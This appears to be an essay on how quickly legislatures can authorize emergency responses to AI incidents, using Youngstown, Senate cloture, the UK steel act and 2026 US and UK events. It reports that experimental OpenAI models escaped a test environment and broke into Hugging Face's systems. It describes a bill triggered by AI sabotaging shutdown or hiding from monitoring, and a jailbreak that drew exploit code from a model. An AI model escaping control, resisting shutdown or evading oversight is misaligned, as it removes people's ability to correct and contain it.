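# Whether legislatures can act fast enough to authorize AI emergency responses

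## How a legislature authorizes an emergency response

In a constitutional democracy, the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the departments below them, may use only the powers that a constitution or a statute gives it. Existing statutes cover ordinary business but may not cover a new kind of emergency. If an AI system causes serious harm, or seems about to, officials may want to take over the equipment it runs on, spend money that no budget provides, or order its developer to stop running it. Their lawyers may find no law that clearly allows these actions. The legislature can pass one, but most legislatures are designed to act slowly.

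In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Within days, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in response, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill was meant to give the federal government what one of them, Ted Lieu, called "clear authority and process" for shutting such models down.

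Lieu was asking for an *authorization*, a law that permits the executive to do something it could not otherwise lawfully do. The best-known recent example is the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which the US Congress enacted a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Acting without authority

Ordering a company to stop a model or seizing its servers deprives it of the use of its property. Without a statute behind the order, the government cannot lawfully threaten a penalty if the company refuses. Spending also requires a law, because the US Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a law that sets funds aside for a purpose.

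The leading American case on an executive acting in an emergency without legislative authorization is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court ordered the government to stop on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, despite the government's claim that a stoppage would endanger the nation. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come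 from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave Truman that power, and neither his command of the armed forces nor his duty to execute the laws allowed him to make law.

Truman did have statutes he could have used, though. Two laws let a president seize property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met them, and it described the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". He could also have ordered the strikers back to work for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow the seizure of plants in labour disputes. Truman disliked the powers he had and used one that Congress had refused to grant, so the case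 is weaker evidence about an executive who has no emergency powers at all. In a separate opinion, which the National Constitution Center treats as the influential one in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed will.

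The seizure order stood for nearly eight weeks before the Court struck it down. An executive branch that needs a model offline for three days might therefore achieve that before any judge rules, if the company complies.

Officials seldom admit to acting without legal authority. More often they stretch an old statute. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule) collects examples. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans but not purchases, so they structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan. Officials can also use existing statutes to obtain money. President Trump's proclamation of a border emergency on 15 February 2019, which Weitzman (2021) discusses, invoked a statute on military construction funds.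 Alternatively, officials can act first and seek approval later, as Lincoln did in the opening months of the Civil War. Congress ratified his measures afterwards.

### Before, during and after

A legislature can act before an emergency by giving the executive a *standing power*, which can be used without a new vote. Taft–Hartley's eighty-day order was one example. Satya Thallam, a former Senate committee aide, counted nearly 150 statutory powers that a declaration of national emergency may make available to a president. In his testimony, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024), he likened them to tools in a vault.

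For AI, the relevant power is a *shutdown power*, the legal authority for a government to order a company to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system or data centre. Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create one. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary of homeland security could issue an order after finding, for instance, that a system had sabotaged a shutdown instruction, concealed its actions from monitoring, or through unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require the developer to limit access or cut computing power. The developer, rather than the government, would carry out the order.

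Legislators can also draft a *standby bill* before a crisis and keep it ready to introduce when one comes. The bill gives the executive no new authority until it passes. Committee staff could, for example, agree with both parties this year on the text of a shutdown power and file it only on the day a model escapes its developer's control.

A legislature that decides early has to foresee what an emergency will require, which is difficult. Thallam quotes Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1791 that the means of meeting national exigencies are of "such infinite variety" that government needs wide discretion in choosing them. Hamilton was defending a national bank that Congress wanted to charter, so the passage is not really about presidents, but the difficulty he describes is real. Read literally, the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced might have missed the Hugging Face breach, the incident that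 prompted it. The bill's "covered incidents" exclude anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or other structured testing, and its covered systems are those a company offers to outsiders. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

Legislators who write a law during an emergency have less to guess about because they know roughly what has happened, but they work under pressure and depend on what the executive tells them. Congress enacted the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance and police powers, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks.

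The remaining option is to let the executive act first and have the legislature vote afterwards. The rule for what happens if the legislature does nothing then matters more than the rule for how it votes. Under a *confirmation window*, an executive measure lapses after a set period unless the legislature approves it. In Kentucky, for example, a governor who declares a disaster has thirty days unless the legislature grants more (Schwab 2026). A *disapproval vote* ends an executive action that would otherwise continue. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, for example, but if it doesn't, the president can renew the emergency every year. In 1952 nobody had settled in advance what Congress's inaction would mean, so the question had to be resolved through a lawsuit.

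A vote afterwards can also be too blunt. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, surveyed the emergency statutes of all fifty US states during the pandemic and concluded that they left every substantive decision to the governor. The legislature could only end the whole emergency or leave it alone, even if it wanted schools open and hospitals protected.

Some further terms come from parliamentary procedure:

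- A *joint resolution* is a measure that both chambers of Congress pass and that becomes law if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The 2001 authorization of force was one.
- *Cloture* is the US Senate vote, normally needing 60 senators, that limits further debate. If 41 of the 100 hold out against a shutdown bill, its supporters cannot force a final vote this way.
- *Unanimous consent* is agreement to skip a chamber's ordinary steps. A Senate leader could ask to pass a bill the same afternoon, and one member's objection would stop it.
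- A *quorum* is the number of members who must be present for a chamber to do business. In the US House, with every seat filled, it is 218 of 435.
- A *fast-track procedure* guarantees a vote by a fixed time and limits debate, amendment and delay. Weiss proposes one for state legislatures, so that they would have to take up a governor's pandemic policies.
- A *sunset clause* ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A shutdown power with a two-year sunset, enacted in January 2027, would expire in January 2029.

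### Three clocks

A legislature's speed depends on three intervals, though "fast enough" usually refers to only one, the time it takes to pass a law. A legislature can be quick in one interval and far too slow in another.

Passage time runs from proposal to signature. The authorization of force was signed seven days after the 2001 attacks. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, 126 days after its introduction, though Lieu was pressing for a vote before the end of that Congress.

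The readiness clock runs from the signature until an official can give an effective order and somebody can carry it out. How long that takes depends heavily on the kind of power. An authorization to use force needs little preparation, since the armed forces already exist. A shutdown power needs rules, staff who can judge a technical report, and developers who have built the means to throttle their own systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu's bill would require the rules within 90 days of enactment and give companies 15 days to report an incident. Even if Congress passed the bill overnight, the government could not respond overnight. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He was arguing against the bill, but a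 supporter could take the same remark as a reason to pass it well before anyone needs it. Delay can also make a standing power unusable. In the steel case, the government called the Defense Production Act too slow to use, even though it had been law for well over a year.

The correction clock is the time a legislature takes to repair a mistake. Repealing an emergency power requires another law, which a president who likes the power can veto. Sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, gives examples of how long correction can take. India authorized special powers for an emergency in 1965 and used them again in 1975 for an emergency with a very different cause. In 1962, Colombia's parliament made permanent all the temporary emergency decrees issued from 1949 to 1958.

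A deadline limits how long an executive can act without the legislature only if the executive respects it. Michigan law let a governor's declaration of emergency run for 28 days without the legislature's approval. When the legislature refused to extend the pandemic emergency beyond 30 April 2020, the governor rescinded her declaration and reissued it, as Postell recounts. The state's supreme court did not rule until October that her authority under that statute had ended on 30 April.

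### The case for the executive, and its critics

Hamilton made the classic argument for executive speed in Federalist 70, one of the 1787–88 essays urging Americans to adopt the Constitution. He argued that one person can act more decisively, secretly and quickly than a large assembly.

Posner and Vermeule give the modern version, drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that legislatures and courts "come too late" to crises. They argue that before a crisis, nobody knows whom an emergency law will help or hurt. This uncertainty should make lawmaking more impartial, but it also gives each bloc of legislators little reason to push the law onto a crowded agenda. Once a crisis begins, the many members, two chambers and committees that help a legislature deliberate make it too slow to manage events. So the executive responds first, under whatever old statutes it can find, and the legislature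 then grants broad new powers because it has no real alternative.

Their account of who moves first is hard to dispute, but it is weaker evidence on whether legislatures can authorize a response in time. By their own telling, Congress produced major statutes within weeks in both 2001 and 2008, and the Bush administration partly lost control of the drafting and did not get everything it asked for. They also acknowledge that they take current institutions as they are and set aside proposals to improve Congress's procedures. Their argument therefore has little bearing on fast-track votes and confirmation windows, except for one warning. Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents after the Watergate scandal but, they say, then lost the will to enforce them.

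A different objection concerns the quality of fast decisions. Posner, in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, attributes its most powerful form to Stephen Holmes, who argues that an executive bound by rules will make better choices in a crisis than one that is not. If Holmes is right, the rules have to exist before the crisis, so the legislature does much of its useful work beforehand.

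Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, accepts that the executive must act first but disputes how long it should act alone. Ackerman (2004), writing about terrorism, would allow it one week of unilateral emergency power if the legislature is sitting and two at most if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. He reasons that a government facing terrorism is unlikely to be too weak in the short run but quite likely to be too strong in the long run. He also concedes that officials who have emergency machinery will be tempted to use it for moderate crises. His position on the first few days is fairly close to Posner and Vermeule's, but they disagree about the second week, when Ackerman expects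 a legislature to be capable of a real decision.

Scheppele doubts the premise of urgency. In case studies of emergency governments that the International Commission of Jurists prepared in the early 1980s, she found that governments typically roll out emergency powers over weeks, months or years, even when a threat appears suddenly, and produce a great deal of law in the process. If that holds generally, a legislature usually has time to take part. But parliaments in her cases often helped to marginalize themselves, sometimes by handing over standing powers through ordinary legislation. The cases also involve detention, censorship and military rule, where the government largely sets the pace. In an AI incident, the pace may depend on the software, and a government could respond to an intrusion that is over in a weekend only with powers it already had.

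## How quickly governments and legislatures responded to AI incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government dealt with two AI incidents less than six weeks apart. In June the Commerce Department used an existing statute to restrict two new Anthropic models three days after their release. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and two members of Congress proposed a shutdown power in response, which Congress had not enacted by the start of December.

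### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

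| Date (2026) | Days from the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | −10 | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary government vetting of new models |
| 9 June | −3 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 0 | Commerce sends the order; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 18 June | 6 | Four House members ask Lutnick for his legal basis and evidence |
| 23 June | 11 | An Anthropic customer sues |
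| 26 June | 14 | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" using Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 18 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | 19 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Lutnick's order restricting foreign access took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide, including Americans.

He did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and said that several weaker ones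 found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government's side is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). The House members who wrote to Lutnick asked him for the technical evaluations, which they evidently had not seen. If Anthropic is right, the government moved very fast against a fairly ordinary flaw.

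Anthropic and the government negotiated an end to the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

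### Whether the government already had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security, but National Law Review describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licence applications, which helps explain how the department could act three days after the release.

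The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a Commerce Department regulation that requires licences where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the Commerce Department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access, which legislators would hardly need to do if the department already had it.

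*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that it is a stretch to say Anthropic "releases" technology to someone who uses Fable, because that person sees only its replies, never its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Commerce could answer that a rival can train a copy on a model's replies. The essay responds that engineers can also slowly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exempt finished programs.

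This is the stretching of old statutes that Posner and Vermeule describe, and the courts had little time to stop it. The customer that sued on 23 June was a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, which argued that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Lutnick got what he wanted in 18 days, about a third as long as Truman's steel order stood.

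Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Two Democratic and two Republican legislators made similar complaints in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked him twelve questions, including whether he had followed the notice and interagency procedures in the same statute, whether rival models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume. They requested answers by 26 June, the day he issued the partial exemption.

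The administration held that it needed no new law. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, since the 2 June executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". In September, Trump wrote that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

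That fairly describes what happened in June, when both models were offline soon after the letter arrived. But the department's tool works only if there is an export to control and a company that obeys. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so it is hard to see what the export would have been, apart from access by OpenAI's foreign staff.

### Congress after the Hugging Face breach

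Hugging Face announced the intrusion in mid-July without knowing whose AI agent was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

| Date (2026) | Days from OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 14 September | 55 | Trump says AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president |
| 15 September | 56 | Speaker Mike Johnson says AI companies can regulate themselves |
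| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers |
| 26 November | 128 | The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee |
| 1 December | 133 | The main rival bill is still under revision |

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, had a text ready two days after the disclosure, so drafting did not delay Congress. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) linked their bill to June's export controls as well as to the breach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the rival FRONTIER Act. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Its number is eight higher than that of Lieu's bill, so its sponsors probably filed it on 23 July or soon afterwards. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),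 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates it to June, but that seems to be the date of an earlier discussion draft.

By mid-September the leaders of both chambers had made it fairly clear that neither bill would move before the elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports their positions and Trump's. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Johnson thought fears for humanity's survival were overstated and worried that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a solution that could reach a vote. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday.

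Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use the fastest route available by asking on 16 September for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. He told Everett and Gold, for *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), that he was unsure whether anyone would object. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after.

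Legislators who did want a law disagreed about what it should contain. Lieu had chosen Homeland Security to give the orders, but Trahan preferred Commerce to what she called the national security apparatus, saying the public could see the work at Commerce. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The FRONTIER Act would also override some state AI laws, and it lost support among Democrats and safety advocates as a result.

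The elections changed who will sit in Congress from 3 January 2027. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Lieu said on 9 November that his bill could pass in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Obernolte also hoped to pass the bill he had co-written before 3 January, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But Trahan was rewriting that bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. In the new Congress, the 56 Democratic senators will still be four short of the 60 needed for cloture,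 and if Trump vetoes a bill, supporters will need about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him.

Congress did act on other AI issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. The bill had been introduced in September, so the Senate was evidently able to take up new AI-related legislation within about two months, though it had not yet held a final vote. Leaders in both parties also backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

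### The British government's clause

UK ministers had an advantage over Lieu and Trahan because a suitable government bill was already before Parliament. They had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services, on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament. At first they kept AI out of it. In a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a minister asked an MP to withdraw AI amendments because the bill was "technology-agnostic".

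By early June Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, had tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that UK Parliament lists as *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. On 16 June, four days after the Fable order and five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, the Commons finished its work on the bill without adopting the amendment. A backbencher's amendment had little chance against the government's majority. MPs also rejected a different amendment, on digital sovereignty, that day by 255 votes to 77, as Valerie Vaz MP records in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

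The breach revived the idea in the House of Lords, where by early September peers were calling for emergency powers, including an AI kill switch (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq. Sobel also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely become law without government support. According to Mondaq, a comprehensive government AI bill is unlikely before late 2027.

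Ministers then moved quickly on a narrower measure, strengthening the cyber bill against AI risks. On 12 October they announced that they would explore this, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later, 90 days after OpenAI's disclosure, they tabled a new clause, as Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

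Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that this was the last substantive stage for amendments and that Monday 26 October would probably be the only real chance to examine the clause. She read it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalize those that refuse. Jack Miller, whose company sells AI security, described a more modest power in *Cyber security*, a column for the broadcaster LBC. He read it as allowing the government to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Neither writer describes a power to switch anything off.

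After the Lords added the clause, the bill went back to the Commons, where MPs debated it in late November, probably on the 24th. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her with one. Five weeks after tabling the clause, the government could not readily say what it was for, which lends some support to Smith's complaint about scrutiny.

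After the bill becomes law, ministers will still need to consult industry and make regulations. ComplianceHub.wiki (2026), a guide for companies, expected royal assent, the last step in making the law, in late 2026 and little practical effect until about 2028. Britain was quicker than the United States to put AI incidents into a bill, but it chose a much less contentious power and may need more than a year to make it usable.

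### State legislatures

California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, mainly requiring safety plans and incident reports, so neither law was a response to the events of 2026. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have placed similar requirements on large developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June the bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

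Voters were more active than that record might suggest. In the November elections they approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, though their concern was the data centres themselves rather than AI models.

### Unable or unwilling

The 133 days are better evidence of how fast Congress acts when its leaders don't want an AI law than of how fast it can pass one. Johnson and Trump opposed new restrictions outright, and Thune never had an agreed bill to bring to the floor. In 2001, when the leaders of both parties wanted an authorization, Congress produced one in a week.

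No legislature has yet faced an AI event with mass casualties, so nobody knows whether one would unite legislators as the attacks of September 2001 did. Johnson's argument that companies can police themselves would be much harder to make after several hundred deaths. But members might disagree about whether the AI system had caused the deaths, a question that hardly arose in 2001. The summer's incidents ended without help from legislators. Anthropic complied with its order within hours, and OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards by the time Lieu filed his bill. A developer that refused to cooperate, or one that had lost control of its model, would have put more pressure on Congress and tested the administration's claim that it already had enough power.

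Events in 2026 show more about how legislatures respond to near misses than to disasters. People who want shutdown powers in place before a disaster have to hope that a smaller incident will persuade legislators to act. The Hugging Face breach was about as clear a warning as they could expect. A bipartisan bill followed in two days, but four months later no committee had approved it.

In November a cross-party group in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Its three chairs are Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. According to Lau and colleagues, members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise the House on what to do.

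That could save time. After the Fable order, House members spent six days producing a list of questions, and a caucus with good contacts might have had some of the answers by then. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot send a bill to the floor or compel a company to hand over records, so it would depend on a committee willing to act and on what its contacts chose to share. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, which could be given formal powers. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against such a panel in November to protect their own jurisdictions.

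## The shortest time in which a bill can become law

If nobody who could block a bill objects, Congress can pass it in a day, as it did with the emergency banking law of March 1933. A single senator who objects can make it take most of a week. A British government with a secure majority can pass a bill quickly with less difficulty. In April 2025 ministers put a bill before Parliament on a Saturday morning and had power over the country's steelworks by six that evening.

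### From introduction to signature in Congress

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a bill drafted by the White House needs a sponsor. Nobody can stop a member from introducing a bill while the chamber is in session. In the House, the Speaker then refers the bill to a committee, and most bills go no further because the committee chair never schedules a vote on them.

The quickest way around the committee is *suspension of the rules*. A member moves to suspend the rules and pass the bill, and the House debates for 40 minutes, allows no amendments and then votes, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*. Passage requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 if all 435 members vote, so 146 opponents can defeat the bill. The Speaker alone can also block the motion, because no member has a right to make it, according to the Congressional Research Service's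 *Suspension of the Rules in the House*. Suspension is ordinarily available only from Monday to Wednesday and in the last six days of a session, according to Hobnob Blog's *Suspend the Rules / Suspension of the Rules*, though the House can agree to use it on other days.

A bill with majority support but less than two-thirds needs a *special rule*, a resolution from the House Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate for one bill and passes by simple majority. The House normally has to wait until the next legislative day to consider a special rule, unless two-thirds agree to consider it immediately. But a majority can waive that wait in advance, and it can also waive the requirement that members have 72 hours to read a bill. The Speaker effectively controls the Rules Committee, so a Speaker who dislikes a bill can also block this route. Members can force a vote with a petition signed by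 218 of them, but only after the bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days, which is too slow for an emergency.

In the Senate, unanimous consent can replace every remaining step, including committee consideration, and the whole process takes a minute or two. Leaders usually check with every senator's office beforehand.

Both chambers must pass identical text. The fastest way is for the second chamber to pass the first chamber's bill unchanged. If it changes anything, the bill goes back for another vote, and everyone who could have stopped it the first time gets another chance. The president can sign the bill the same day or take up to ten days, not counting Sundays.

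### One senator against eighty

Suppose 80 senators support a bill creating a shutdown power, 19 are undecided, and one is determined to stop it. The opponent cannot win against 80 votes, but by refusing unanimous consent he can make the supporters go through cloture twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that most bills face at least two possible filibusters (attempts to block a vote by prolonging debate). The first is on the motion to proceed, which asks the Senate to take the bill up, and the second is on the bill itself.

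To end debate on each, 16 senators file a cloture motion under Senate Rule XXII. The Senate normally votes on that motion two session days later. If cloture succeeds, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the Senate votes on the question itself.

The calendar below assumes that the bill is already on the Senate's list of business. Getting it there can take a day or two if someone objects. The calendar also assumes that the Senate convenes at 10 a.m., holds each cloture vote an hour later and then sits through the night.

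| Day | Ordinary cloture | With the bipartisan shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Supporters file cloture on the motion to proceed | Supporters file cloture on the motion to proceed |
| Tuesday | Intervening day | Senate votes for cloture, then at once to proceed; supporters file cloture on the bill |
| Wednesday | 11 a.m.: Senate votes for cloture; 30 hours begin | Intervening day |
| Thursday | 5 p.m.: Senate votes to proceed; supporters file cloture on the bill | 11 a.m.: Senate votes for cloture; 30 hours begin |
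| Friday | Intervening day | 5 p.m.: Senate passes the bill |
| Saturday | 11 a.m.: Senate votes for cloture; 30 hours begin | |
| Sunday | 5 p.m.: Senate passes the bill | |

The Senate has had a shortcut since 2013. If both party leaders and seven more senators from each party sign the first cloture motion, the Senate votes on it the next session day and skips the first 30 hours of debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2015). If 80 senators support a bill, they should be able to collect those signatures.

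The 30 hours are a maximum, and an opponent with no allies would struggle to fill them because each senator may speak for only one hour after cloture. If everyone else stayed silent, the ordinary route could in principle end on Friday and the shortcut on Thursday. The intervening days are harder to avoid because skipping them requires unanimous consent, which the opponent has already refused.

How long this takes also depends on how much inconvenience the 80 will accept. If the Senate sat only from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. and took weekends off, the ordinary route would take exactly two weeks, from Monday to Monday. Leaders can sometimes avoid the first filibuster by putting their text into an unrelated bill that has already come back from the House, because the Senate can take up such a bill without debate, but the House then has to vote again.

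### Seven hours for the steel bill

A British bill goes through the same stages in each House: a formal first reading, a second reading on its principles, a committee stage on its details, a report stage and a third reading. In the Commons, a government with a majority can pass a motion that schedules all of these stages for one sitting and sets a time for debate to end. The Lords cannot hold two stages on the same day unless they agree to set aside the standing order that forbids it. No party has a majority in the Lords, so ministers need some cooperation from peers outside their party.

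The UK Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on 12 April 2025. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was refusing to buy enough raw materials for the country's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe, and ministers said the furnaces might fail within days. Parliament was on its Easter break, so the government asked for a recall.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. | The government publishes the bill |
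| 11:00 a.m. | The Commons meets and approves the timetable |
| 12 noon | Commons deadline for amendments; the Lords meet and begin a general debate without waiting for the bill |
| 2:00 p.m. | Debate ends in the Commons, which passes the bill soon afterwards |
| 2:41 p.m. | First reading in the Lords |
| 4:45 p.m. | The Lords begin to consider amendments |
| 5:17 p.m. | The Lords pass the bill unamended |
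| 6:00 p.m. | Royal assent |

The times come from Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), the official record, and from Parallel Parliament's *All 11 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 12th Apr 2025* (2025). MPs had three hours for the whole bill. Peers had about the same and spent 28 minutes of it on amendments. One MP who supported the bill told Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, that he had had only ten minutes to read it.

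The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the secretary of state order a steel company to keep using equipment in England that is at risk of falling idle. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can do anything its managers could, including hiring staff and making payments, and can enter the site by force. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison. The Act took effect on the day it passed and has no expiry date.

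The law also covers every steelmaker in England, though ministers were worried about only one. Reynolds explained that a bill naming British Steel would have had to follow a slower procedure for bills that single out private interests, so the rush made the law broader than it needed to be. Jeremy Wright, a former attorney general, complained that the powers reached Tata Steel too and were not limited to blast furnaces.

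Many members wanted a sunset clause. In the Commons, the chair had selected amendments for debate, but the committee stage began after 2 p.m., too late to debate them. The chair does not put undebated amendments to a vote, so MPs never voted on a sunset clause. In the Lords, the Conservative Lord Hunt proposed that the power to give orders should end after a year. The minister, Baroness Jones, replied that the situation was too uncertain for a fixed date and that the government might have to come back and "do it all again". Her colleague in the Commons had argued instead that a deadline would weaken the government's negotiating position with Jingye.

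Ministers refused the sunset in the Lords mainly because they didn't want one, not because time was short. The Commons timetable reserved an hour for considering any Lords changes, and MPs were waiting in the building. Ministers instead offered a report to Parliament every four sitting weeks and a Lords debate within six months, and Hunt withdrew his amendment. Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) records that the Lords debated the Act on 23 October. If that was the promised debate, it was eleven days late.

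Even in Britain, bills rarely become law in a single day. According to the Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad*, the previous one to do so was the bill on future relations with the European Union, which both Houses passed on 30 December 2020.

### What a government should explain before it hurries

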